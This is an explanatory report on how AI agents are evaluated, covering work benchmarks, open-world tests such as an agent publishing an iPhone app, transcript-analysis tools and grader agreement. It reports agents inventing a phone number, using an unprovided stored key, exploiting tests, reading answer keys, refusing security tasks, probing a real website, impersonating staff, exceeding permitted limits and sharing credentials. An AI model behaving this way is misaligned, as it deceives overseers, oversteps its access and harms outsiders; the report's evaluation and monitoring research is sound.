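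### What the newer results show

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the Remote Labor Index's projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. The best agent at the benchmark's release completed 2.5%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) puts the top result in July at 16.1%. The benchmark has 240 projects, so the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, or from six projects to 38, is far too large to be chance. But the newer models also had a stronger harness, which may account for some of the improvement.

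Scale AI noted that the projects completed by the first agents were mostly sound effects, logos and other creative work, plus some data and writing projects. It concluded that agents were good at making something new from a simple prompt and bad at complex editing or following a detailed brief. This fits Ho's experience with his article. But the best agent completed only six projects successfully, so the pattern is based on a small sample. Results from 2025 are also a poor guide to what agents can do now.

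PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 26.2% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam. On the hardest tier, it passed 8.6%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed none. A missing file or a mistake in one part was enough to fail a task. Song later placed Fable 5 in the same performance group as GPT-5.5 and Composer 2.5. Fable 5 cost about $15.70 per task, compared with $3.80 for GPT-5.5 and $1.33 for Composer 2.5. An employer that can check the work cheaply might therefore do better to run the cheapest of the three, several times if necessary.

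The first top score on GDPx was 12%, by Claude Opus 5.5. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. Kan and colleagues see the low scores as an advantage because they leave room to distinguish future models. The current ranking is still imprecise. If all 206 tasks count equally and are pass or fail, the 2.9-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 is six tasks, and the standard error of the difference is about 3 points.

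The scores are also harder to interpret because safety filters sometimes stop Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that leaves out these three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They consider either ranking defensible. A biology company should count a refusal as a failure because the work doesn't get done, while a law firm can ignore the biology tasks. Because the second ranking changes both the fields and the grading, comparing a model's positions in the two rankings doesn't isolate the effect of refusals.

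### GDPval without its expert graders

Expert grading made GDPval expensive to run. A professional in the relevant occupation compares a model's work with another professional's, without knowing which is which, and decides which is better or whether they are equally good. A score of 50% therefore means that the model's work is about as good as a professional's.

OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. According to the notes in *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Two graders choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time. The automated grader exceeded that rate by 16 points and the experts by 21, so its agreement above chance was about three-quarters of theirs.

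If experts disagree because their tastes vary, much of the disagreement averages out over 220 tasks, but a model judge's bias toward long documents would not. The same notes report that the automated grader agreed less with the experts on work by capable OpenAI models. It may have favored its own family of models, but lower agreement alone doesn't show whether it favored those models or marked them down.

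Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, so the overall figure of 66% probably overstates how well the grader can judge the best models, which buyers most want to compare. The best models have also improved much since OpenAI tested the grader. Hong reports that models preferred their own output to better human work on Epoch AI's tasks, which is another reason for caution about using them as judges.

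In GDPval-AA, the best-known automated version of GDPval, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis has a model compare two agents' work and converts the results into Elo ratings. The ratings show which agent the model tends to prefer, but not whether either agent's work is as good as a professional's, because the professional's work is no longer part of the comparison. An agent could gain 200 points and still produce nothing that an employer would accept. GDPval-AA is cheap enough to run on every new model and may rank them well, but its ratings don't measure progress toward the level of a human expert.

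### One employer's needs

The choice of work can greatly affect how two models compare. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are about level on Epoch AI's index, but Fable 5.2 leads by 17 points on Epoch AI's own tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead on GDPx. The small GDPx gap may be chance, but Fable 5.2's lead clearly doesn't carry over to GDPx, so no single ranking of the two would serve every buyer.

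Kan and colleagues argue that praise for models on social media reflects how pleasant the models are to work with, and that GDPx measures their real ability in hard fields. They find OpenAI's latest models very unpleasant to use. It makes sense to ignore this when tracking the limits of AI, but an employer's own test should include the time spent on instructions and corrections, which may be greater with an unpleasant agent.

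The media company Every (2026) has built a personal benchmark for each employee, making its tests more specific to one user than Epoch AI's. These benchmarks turn the corrections that people already give to AI into checks for grading any model. They can cover preferences that no public test would include, such as how many ideas belong on a slide. After running his own benchmark, Mike Taylor, the company's head of evaluations, concluded that a smaller model could do much of his daily work. Such a result can save money immediately, but other people can learn almost nothing about the model from it.

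Fixed benchmarks can support broader claims and are open to more scrutiny. Agents' Last Exam draws on more than 250 professionals and has over 100 times as many tasks as the October Automation Report. Someone choosing an agent can use such a benchmark to make a shortlist, then test those agents on tasks from their own work. Epoch AI's results also offer some guidance to employers with similar tasks, mainly because Hong and colleagues describe the mistakes. For example, a designer who reads about the cluttered graph can quickly check for the same fault.

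Ho would like people in many AI-exposed fields to run tests like his. Together, these tests would cover far more kinds of work than one research group can. But volunteers may be unusually interested in AI, and they would use different standards, so averaging their scores would mean little. Their descriptions of which tasks the AI failed, and why, would be easier to combine.

### When staff judge a possible replacement

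The people best able to judge an agent's work are often those whose jobs the agent could affect. Ho was deciding whether an agent could write articles as well as he does, and someone in that position may look harder for faults than they would in a colleague's draft. But someone who wants to be rid of a task may accept mediocre work, and Ho described the publishing job as boring. Managers who want to cut costs may also be too lenient.

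Outside graders have less at stake, but they know less about what the employer needs. The Remote Labor Index defines success as work that a paying client would accept, yet its evaluators are not the clients who ordered the projects. GDPval's graders don't work for a particular employer, but they belong to occupations that the models might replace, which could bias their grades. Hiding the source of each piece of work protects against this bias only if the graders can't guess the source.

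An employer can measure markers' bias against AI work. It could take ten documents written by staff and tell half the markers that they are human work and the other half that they are AI work. If the documents score eight points lower when labelled as AI work, the markers are penalising the label, and the employer should distrust failures by roughly that margin or less. It could also ask markers whether they would send out each draft, correct it or start again, then check what they do with similar drafts in their normal work. Ho's decision to rewrite the article from scratch is good evidence because judging the draft too harshly would have made extra work for him.

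## Case reports of a single long task in the real world

Ho's trial at Epoch AI is an example of what Kapoor and colleagues call an open-world evaluation, a test on one or a few long tasks in real settings, judged mainly by studying the trajectory. They classify tests along five dimensions:

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Sealed copies of websites and software | Live services and real users |
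| Length | Work that takes a person minutes or hours | Work that takes a person days or weeks |
| Number of tasks | Dozens or hundreds | One or a few |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | People may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test |
| Method of judging | An average score | Close study of what the agent did |

No single dimension decides whether an evaluation belongs in this category. For example, Kapoor and colleagues include an experiment in which agents wrote a compiler, even though the environment was sealed, because it was one long task and people judged it by examining the work in detail.

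### Why benchmark scores can be too high or too low

Developers can train models on the kind of precise, automatically graded tasks found in benchmarks. Harbor, for instance, is used for both training and testing. A model may therefore improve more at these tasks than at untidy ones. Kapoor and colleagues also cite METR research that found project maintainers would reject many SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests.

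Scores can also be too low. An agent that can do a job may fail because it meets a CAPTCHA or hits a website's rate limit. A person could easily clear these obstacles in one run, but not in hundreds. Budgets are also a problem. The app experiment described below cost about $1,000, so 300 tasks at that price would cost $300,000 per agent.

Kapoor and colleagues mainly want to know the best an agent can do with plenty of money and some help, because abilities that are expensive today may soon be cheap and common. Knowing this is useful to an app store preparing for spam. But a company choosing an agent usually needs to know its average performance, which an open-world evaluation can't estimate from one run.

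### An agent publishes an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run open-world evaluations regularly. CRUX is based at Princeton University, and MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) lists the project's funders as Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Princeton AI Lab.

In the first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. Other tests had already shown that agents could write code, so Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could also sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill out Apple's forms and deal with its reviewers.

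The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a harness that supports long-running tasks. It had a virtual Mac with administrator rights and control of the screen, along with Gmail, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. The researchers checked on it once a day. They told it that it was being tested and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, but that it could freely ask them to handle obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

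Setting this up took about eight hours of staff time and $50 in model fees. Two dry runs exposed bugs in the setup. The researchers stopped both before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers with test apps. The main run would be a success if the app appeared on the App Store. The researchers also recorded how often people had to step in and whether the agent should have managed without them.

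The agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of the interventions to Apple's rules or a harness crash. The fifth was avoidable. The agent asked for help because it could not find the login details it had been given for the Apple developer account. When a team member suggested reusing the old details, the agent searched for them, found a stored access key and used that to continue.

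The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's review form, which the researchers noticed only when they later read the trajectory. They acknowledge that their warning about unnecessary requests may have encouraged this. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and a screenshot on its store page has obvious formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so a grader that checked only whether it was on the store would have missed all three faults.

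The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to save money, it passed these checks to helper agents and shortened its notes, which reduced the cost from $35 to $3 an hour.

The researchers concluded that agents might soon flood the App Store with spam, and they told Apple four weeks before publishing. The low cost of submission supports this warning, since a spammer would pay for the setup only once and could check for replies much less often. But one approved app doesn't show how Apple would treat many apps from the same source. Apple's reviewers also raised no serious objections, so the run didn't test how the agent would handle a rejection.

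### When people may help

Kapoor and colleagues recommend letting people help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, as long as they record when, why and how they helped. It can be hard to decide which obstacles are unrelated. The researchers describe their decision not to blame the agent for the harness crash as a judgment call. Someone buying the agent and harness together would have reason to count the crash as a failure.

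The result of the app experiment also depends on whether avoidable help counts as failure, because the agent got the app published but received such help.

In some experiments, the outcome depends on human help. Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a model to work as a general-purpose computer. According to Kapoor and colleagues, both agents failed when working alone and resorted to shortcuts that exploited the test. Claude Code, one of the two, succeeded with human guidance. Reporting only the guided attempt would not have shown what the agent could do alone.

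In the second CRUX experiment, the agents failed despite getting help. Although help would have made a success less impressive, it can make their failure more convincing.

### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the main research question from each of two unpublished AI papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model that analyzes tables.

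Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw had six days, $3,000 for model fees and additional computing power for experiments for each question. An author of the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the original findings because they are unpublished, and the reviewer has spent months on the same question.

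Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had surveyed the literature, fixed computing problems and run hundreds of experiments, nearly all without help. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring approaches but settled on one after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their own AI reviewer had never recommended accepting a draft.

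The researchers intervened three times, to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask the agents to make their papers more readable. The last request helped with something the reviewers were grading, so it would have complicated a positive result. Both papers failed despite the help, which makes the negative result stronger.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Expert reviews also vary. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. This variation matters less here because the agents' papers were not borderline. The agents' AI reviewer also found many of the same faults as the human experts, though it tended to list serious problems alongside minor ones.

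The researchers' views could also have affected the study. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They included collaborators with other views and collected predictions from twelve of them before sharing any results. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept". Most also wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The team says in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that it would like to add "adversarial collaborators" to its core group.

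To check whether the model or harness was responsible, the researchers repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that this agent also ran weak experiments and made no new contribution. Unlike the first setup, which left money unspent, it used its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. Both setups had trouble managing a budget.

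Two questions are too few to represent AI research, and the results apply to models from mid-2026. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The team plans to test newer models on more papers.

### Disputes over a compiler and a shop

People can agree on what an agent did and still disagree about what it proves. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, and the result could compile Linux, a widely used operating system.

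According to Kapoor and colleagues, the compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of tests for GCC, an established compiler. But users complained that it could not compile "hello world", the traditional first program, without further setup. The programs it produced were also less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimizations turned off, and bug fixes tended to break working features.

Some expert opinion was negative, but Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created widely used compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

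Kapoor and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to uncertainty about what the experiment was supposed to measure. It was strong evidence that agents could work productively for two weeks on a well-defined task, but weak evidence that they could produce a compiler fit for everyday use. They therefore recommend that testers specify which ability they are measuring and what success would imply. Even the finding about productive work may not apply to other projects, because a compiler has a precise specification and many existing tests, so agents can check their progress much more easily than on most projects.

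The results of Anthropic's office shop depended on who the customers were. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude agent choose the stock, set the prices and deal with customers. Kapoor and colleagues report that the agent lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented information and excessive discounts. In a second phase with newer models, Anthropic reported that the shop made a profit every week. But journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated the agent into giving everything away.

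The weekly profit is evidence that the agent could serve ordinary customers, but the journalists' test shows that it could not reliably resist hostile ones. A shop open to the public needs an agent that can do both. Andon Labs has since given another Claude-based agent a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, where its duties include hiring staff. Rent, location and publicity will also affect that shop's profits, so profit alone will be a poor measure of the agent's ability.

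### What one run supports

A single success shows that an agent can complete a task, but very little about how often it would. At one-sided 95% confidence, one success in one run rules out only success rates below 5%. If an agent published an app on its only attempt, for example, its success rate could still be 10%. One failure in one run rules out only rates above 95%.

A tester would need five successes in five runs to rule out success rates below 50%, and 29 successes in 29 runs to rule out rates below 90%. At $1,000 each, those 29 runs would cost $29,000, and Apple's reviewers would have to check 29 test apps.

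A low success rate can still matter. If a spammer's agent succeeded 10% of the time and each attempt cost $25, each published app would cost $250 on average. A business with a launch date could not rely on the same agent.

These calculations assume that the testers would have reported a failure. If ten teams each try a task that an agent completes 10% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If only successful teams publish, readers will think the agent is more reliable than it is. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar criticism, that developers could submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances.

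Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that one or a few runs can't reliably rank agents, because results may vary more between runs of the same agent than between different agents. They suggest that testers who can afford enough runs report success rates for a given budget.

These tests are also hard to repeat fairly. Apple may change its forms, and the web may come to contain more instructions for an agent to follow, so a later success could reflect greater ability or better information. Kapoor and colleagues released the full trajectories from the app experiment so that others could check their analysis. Outside checks are valuable because a long trajectory can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and one team is likely to miss something. However, the release also gives future agents a worked example. Shadow evaluations partly avoid this problem because testers can use a new unpublished question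 each time.

### Harm to people outside the test

Tests on live systems can affect people who never agreed to take part. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails in AI Village, a project where agents pursue open-ended goals together.

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events involving the company Trajectory Labs, in which agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff but did not access any private data. This happened in October 2026, during an alignment evaluation (a test of whether AI behaves as intended) run by others.

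The UK AI Security Institute found that agents exceeded the permitted limits in 10 of 122 test runs. They did so 19 times in total, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. Most of these actions came from one sustained line of activity, so they are not independent. The Record reports that agents in supposedly separate sessions also found each other through GitHub and shared login details.

The activity began on July 25. The institute detected it on July 28, when a security system flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and contained it within an hour. A monitor that recognized the earlier actions could have limited the harm, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' recommendation that a second agent watch the first in real time and flag anything unusual. Checking once a day, as they did in the app experiment, may be too slow.

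Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a security test in which agents with internet access tried to break into a real website in a handful of runs. Irregular's engineers had chosen a fictional company name for the test without realizing that it matched a real web domain. Irregular normally checks for such matches, but this domain was little known. Testers can avoid the problem by using addresses that end in ".test" or ".example", which nobody can register. Blocking internet access when the task doesn't need it would add further protection.

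Fixed benchmarks can also affect outsiders if the agents being tested use the live web. A report in Transluce's *Incident Investigations* describes agents trying to get around websites' registration requirements and bot checks during public benchmark runs, but finds no evidence that they succeeded.

Requiring a person's approval before an agent sends, buys or publishes anything can prevent some harm. In the app experiment, the agent could not release the app until the researchers approved it. But a person who corrects each email before approving it is also helping with the task, so testers should record those corrections as interventions.

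An agent tested with safeguards can still cause harm once people start using it. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, told Scientific American that agents will increasingly pursue their assigned goals in ways their operators didn't foresee, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent this. A user who tests an agent with a dummy email account, as the research office did, should therefore still limit what the agent can do with a real one.

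## How people watch and judge agent runs, and how far they agree

People who judge an agent's run usually see only part of what the agent did. They may get a recording, a list of steps, a transcript or just the finished file, and any of these can leave out an important detail. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, noticed that their agent had made up a phone number only when they read the trajectory. Even people who see the same material often disagree, so a score depends on who judges the run as well as what they see.

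### Five ways to show a run

| Display | What the reviewer sees | What can stay hidden | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live desktop | The agent's screen as it works | Anything the agent does without using the screen | The whole run, about 15 minutes on Computer Agent Arena |
| Replay | Pictures from before and after each action | The same, plus pauses and brief changes between pictures | Usually much less than the run |
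| Step list with marks | The aim and actions of each step | Whether the aim made sense | Part of a 35-minute session on BrowserArena |
| Searchable transcript | Messages, commands and tool results | Passages that nobody searches for or opens | Minutes for a search, months to read the longest runs |
| Alerts | Events that match a rule | Everything the rule does not cover | A few minutes per alert, including false alarms |

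Computer Agent Arena offers the first two. While the agents work, the user's browser streams both desktops, and a message box appears if an agent asks a question. The replay then shows each action in turn, with a box around every click and a keyboard icon for typing. These marks help because a click often changes little on the screen. However, a replay made of separate pictures leaves out the waiting, which may be one reason speed had so little effect on users' votes.

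BrowserArena's users judged each step only against the agent's own stated aim, so an agent that looks for a train on the wrong company's website can have several steps in a row marked correct. Asking users whether each step also helped with the task would catch this.

Alerts save the most time, but they need careful rules. Suppose an agent takes 5,000 steps, five of them harmful, and a rule flags four of the harmful steps and 1% of the harmless ones. The reviewer gets about 54 alerts, 50 of them false. Checking them at two minutes each takes nearly two hours, and someone who has just dismissed a dozen false alarms may dismiss a real one. A rule that covers only actions that are hard to undo, such as sending, buying and deleting, would interrupt the reviewer less often.

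### Tools for reading transcripts

In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) show why reviewers need to read some transcripts before they automate anything. They ran agents on Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and got unexpectedly low scores. In several low-scoring runs, the agent had declined to take a key step, often calling it "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. A refusal and a lack of skill both score zero, so the score alone doesn't show what the agent can do.

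The researchers searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to see how common refusals were. The search found a few cases but missed others, because models word refusals in many ways. The researchers concluded that they needed a more sophisticated method.

Nobody can read every transcript in a large test, so Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling passes, failures, and runs that nearly hit the step limit. They also suggest checking successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have used a shortcut. Reading five turns on either side of an interesting moment can be more useful than reading the whole run.

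Their examples use Inspect Scout, a free tool that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed with the company Meridian Labs. It runs "scanners", which are programs or model prompts that look for one thing across thousands of transcripts. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, existing scanners look for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and attempts to use unavailable tools. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes another scanner, which checks whether a model's answer follows from its written reasoning. It gives each transcript a label, a confidence rating and a short justification. To avoid false alarms, its prompt tells the scanning model not to mistake an idea the agent only considered for the agent's conclusion.

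Scanners can also expose faults in a test. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) explains that scanners can reveal an agent reading the answer key, or listing every possible answer to satisfy a grader that only searches for the right phrase. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it has used such tools to find and fix cheating in its own tests.

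Docent, by the research organization Transluce, lets people ask questions about agent runs in plain language, such as why an agent fails on Terminal-Bench. Transluce's *Docent Agent* says that the report it produces cites every run behind each claim. Citations make false claims easy to catch, but to find what the report missed, a reviewer has to read a random sample of the runs it didn't cite. Even if a problem appears in none of 30 sampled runs, it could still affect nearly 10% of the uncited runs.

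In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) present a newer tool, built on Inspect Scout, that puts the events of one very long run on a single timeline. They tried it on a run from the shadow evaluation about detecting changes in data. The agent called on helper agents 79 times, and the run produced about 13 million tokens, 89% of them from the helpers. Reading that much text at an ordinary speed would take a person about 16 working weeks.

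The timeline showed that the agent spent most of its effort on practical work and writing the manuscript, with little sustained work on new hypotheses. A reviewer can click on any label to read the passage behind it, but Transect labels helpers by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did. Since the helpers produced most of the text, a reviewer should read a sample of their work before trusting those labels. The timeline also counts turns instead of minutes, so an overnight wait can look as short as a quick reply.

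Pilditch and colleagues warn that a model-assisted analysis involves many choices, such as the judging model, the categories and the length of the passage to label, and that different reasonable choices can lead to different findings. They suggest renaming the categories while keeping their definitions the same. If the model then assigns different labels, it was responding to the names.

No published user studies seem to show that Docent, Inspect Scout or Transect makes reviewers faster or more accurate. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in a set of transcripts, giving the tool to a random half of the reviewers, and counting how many faults each group finds per hour. They should include some faults that the tool's scanners were not designed to detect, because reviewers who trust a tool may stop looking for faults it doesn't flag.

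### How the display can change the verdict

The tool errors that Wang and colleagues could not see in the screen replays came from CoAct-1, the agent that writes code as well as clicking. Its successful runs averaged about three steps, so users had little to watch. A hidden error may lead a user to accept a wrong result, or to mark down an agent that appears to have done nothing. Wang and colleagues believe that hidden failures made CoAct-1 harder to understand and trust, which lost it votes. Showing the agent's commands to a random half of users would test this explanation.

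*BrowserArena* used GPT-4o to compare two agents' runs and pick the better one or declare a tie. Given only the text record of the agents' steps, GPT-4o agreed with the original user in 79% of cases. Agreement fell to 68% when it also received the animations and to 48% with the animations alone, although its reported confidence was higher.

The text-only judge agreed most with the original users, even though those users had also seen the animations. This probably reflects how poorly GPT-4o, a 2024 model, interpreted animations more than how people use them. The drop from 79% to 68% is also only two or three tasks. The drop to 48% is larger and is better evidence that the display matters, at least for this judge.

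Results for newer models are mixed. Shi, Wang and colleagues (*AJ-Bench*, 2026) had two newer models judge runs in office software from screenshots, from a text description of everything on the screen, or from both. Screenshots worked best for Word documents, and the combination worked best for Excel. For PowerPoint, adding screenshots to the text made little difference. Each program had only 24 to 42 runs, so a larger test could easily change the details, but giving a judge more material clearly doesn't guarantee a better verdict.

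The judge also needs to know about the user. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave phone agents requests such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent had to work out the restaurant from the user's history and ask for the time and the number of guests. Claude Opus 5 met 91.6% of the requirements for actions, such as making a reservation, but got everything right on only 47.7% of tasks. The model judge could detect the errors because it received the user's profile and the intended details. Without them, a booking at the wrong restaurant would have looked like a success. People who ask a colleague or a model to mark their tasks therefore need to write down the preferences they would apply themselves.

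### Three measures of agreement

Suppose two colleagues each mark the same 100 drafts as acceptable or not. The table shows two possible sets of drafts, one mostly good and one mixed.

| | Mostly good drafts | Mixed drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 80 | 45 |
| Only the first colleague accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second colleague accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Both reject | 5 | 40 |
| Percentage agreement | 85% | 85% |
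| Agreement expected by chance | 78% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.32 | 0.70 |

**Percentage agreement** is the share of drafts that get the same mark from both colleagues. It is easy to understand, but it can look high just because nearly every draft is good. In the first set, the colleagues accept 90% and 85% of drafts. If they marked drafts at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78% of them.

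**Cohen's kappa** measures how far the markers get from chance toward perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the first set, kappa is (0.85 − 0.78)/(1 − 0.78) = 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

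Krippendorff's alpha pools everyone's marks to calculate the agreement expected by chance, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each marker's own acceptance rate. The two are nearly equal here but differ more when one marker is much stricter. Alpha also works with more than two markers, with missing marks, and with scales on which a 3 is closer to a 4 than to a 1, so it suits larger projects.

The value for the mostly good drafts is low because few drafts were bad, and the colleagues disagreed on 15 while both rejecting only five. It doesn't mean that they were careless. An owner who mainly wants to catch bad work should worry about those disagreements, even though 85% agreement sounds high.

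### How far people agreed

Wang and colleagues had three annotators independently label 100 runs. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.78 for correctness, 0.72 for the preferred agent, 0.70 for efficiency and 0.68 for safety. Values above 0.8 are commonly considered reliable, and values from about 0.67 to 0.8 good enough only for tentative conclusions. All four fall in the tentative range, with safety close to the bottom.

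About a third of Computer Agent Arena's votes were ties. If the left and right agents won equally often and alpha treated the three options as unordered, two random votes would differ 67% of the time. An alpha of 0.72 would then mean that two annotators disagreed on about 0.28 × 67% = 19% of comparisons.

People agreed less on BrowserArena. Newly recruited markers judged 25 of the original comparisons, casting 165 votes that took 57 seconds each on average. Pairs of new markers agreed 57.6% of the time, which would correspond to an alpha of about 0.36 if the three options were equally common. The majority of the new markers agreed with the original user in 63.2% of cases.

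Much of the disagreement involved ties. After the developers removed tie votes, the new markers' majority choice of agent matched the original user's every time, and agreement between individual markers rose to 83%. *BrowserArena* concludes that people rank the agents similarly but differ in how big a gap they need to see before naming a winner.

This is plausible, but removing ties also removes many of the closest contests, on which people are most likely to disagree. It also leaves fewer comparisons. If only 12 were left, agreement on all of them would still be compatible with a true agreement rate of 78%. A tie can also be the most useful verdict for a buyer, who can then choose the cheaper agent. It helps if markers can distinguish "both are good enough" from "neither is", as they can on Computer Agent Arena's form. BrowserArena counted only wins and ordinary ties.

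Neither study tested whether the original users would give the same verdict twice. Asking them to judge the same two runs again a week later would help explain the mismatches. A user who repeats their verdict probably knows something that the new markers don't, while one who changes it may have been careless or found the two runs nearly equal.

### Were BrowserArena's model judges worse than people?

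*BrowserArena* concludes that there is a significant gap between the preferences of people and those of model judges. Its own numbers do not support this. All of these judges worked on the same small set of tasks:

| Judge | Material | Agreement with the original user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text only | 79% |
| GPT-4o | Text and animations | 68% |
| Majority of new human markers | Text and animations | 63.2% |
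| o4-mini | Text and animations | 58% |
| GPT-4o | Animations only | 48% |

Given the same material as the new markers, GPT-4o matched the original users very slightly more often than the human majority did, and o4-mini very slightly less often. Agreement rates of 79%, 63.2% and 58% cannot come from 25 tasks but fit 19, so some tasks may not have been counted. If 19 were counted, the human majority matched the users on 12 tasks, o4-mini on 11, and GPT-4o on 13, or 15 when given only text. The 95% confidence intervals would then be about 41% to 81% for the human majority and 57% to 91% for GPT-4o with text only.

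The 79% is probably a little too high, because it is the best of three results for GPT-4o on the same tasks. Comparing the 79% with the people's 100%, which excludes ties, would also be unfair unless the models' ties were excluded in the same way. The experiment is too small to show whether people or model judges are better at predicting the original user's vote.

### Recent evidence on model judges

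In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of using models to score work that experts had already marked, including student essays, answers about biology and responses to harmful requests. The simplest method, which gives the model one rubric and asks for a score, worked best. Compared with baseline graders, it reduced the average distance from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale, or about a third of a point to a full point on a scale from 1 to 5.

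Splitting the criteria into many smaller ones made the scores worse. The experts in this study had given scores, and a model that adds up many small judgments may weight them differently from an expert. The usual advice to give each requirement its own line still applies when someone needs to know whether a rent is wrong or an email went out. Dev and colleagues also found that a list of items might help smaller models or tasks with many criteria.

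Their best model grader did about as well as or better than a small group of non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. This is a good reason to replace hurried non-expert markers with a model on similar written work. It doesn't show that the model can replace an expert, and most of the graded work was text answers rather than ag
runs.

A model that reads only the record of a run may lack the evidence it needs. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of missing evidence: the state of the files, databases or web pages after the run, and outside knowledge, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. A judging agent can open the file or look up the dose before it decides. Running several copies of a model under names like "strict reviewer" and "friendly reviewer" adds no such evidence if they all score the same text.

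Shi and colleagues measured how much this access helps on 516 runs involving web research, files and databases, and office software. Their measure, F1, combines the share of a judge's passes that were right with the share of good runs that it passed:

| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | – |

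Tools added about 13 points to both judges' scores. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* had earlier found that access to the environment greatly reduced a grader's errors. But the absolute scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that passes every run would get an F1 of 67 if half the runs were good. GPT-5 mini without tools may have done worse than that. Shi and colleagues' claim that their tool-using judges consistently beat the best models without tools holds for DeepSeek-V3.2 but not for GPT-5 mini, which scored lower with tools than Gemini 3 Pro did without them.

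More thinking did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0 at medium effort and 73.8 at high effort. Allowing more steps for inspecting the environment did help, which suggests that a judge with limited compute should use it to look at the evidence.

The correct labels in this test came from people, scripts and models. People checked the labels for the office, file and database tasks. For 27 of the research runs, the labels came from a majority vote of six models, two of which were also judges in the test, so the scores on those runs partly measure agreement among models.

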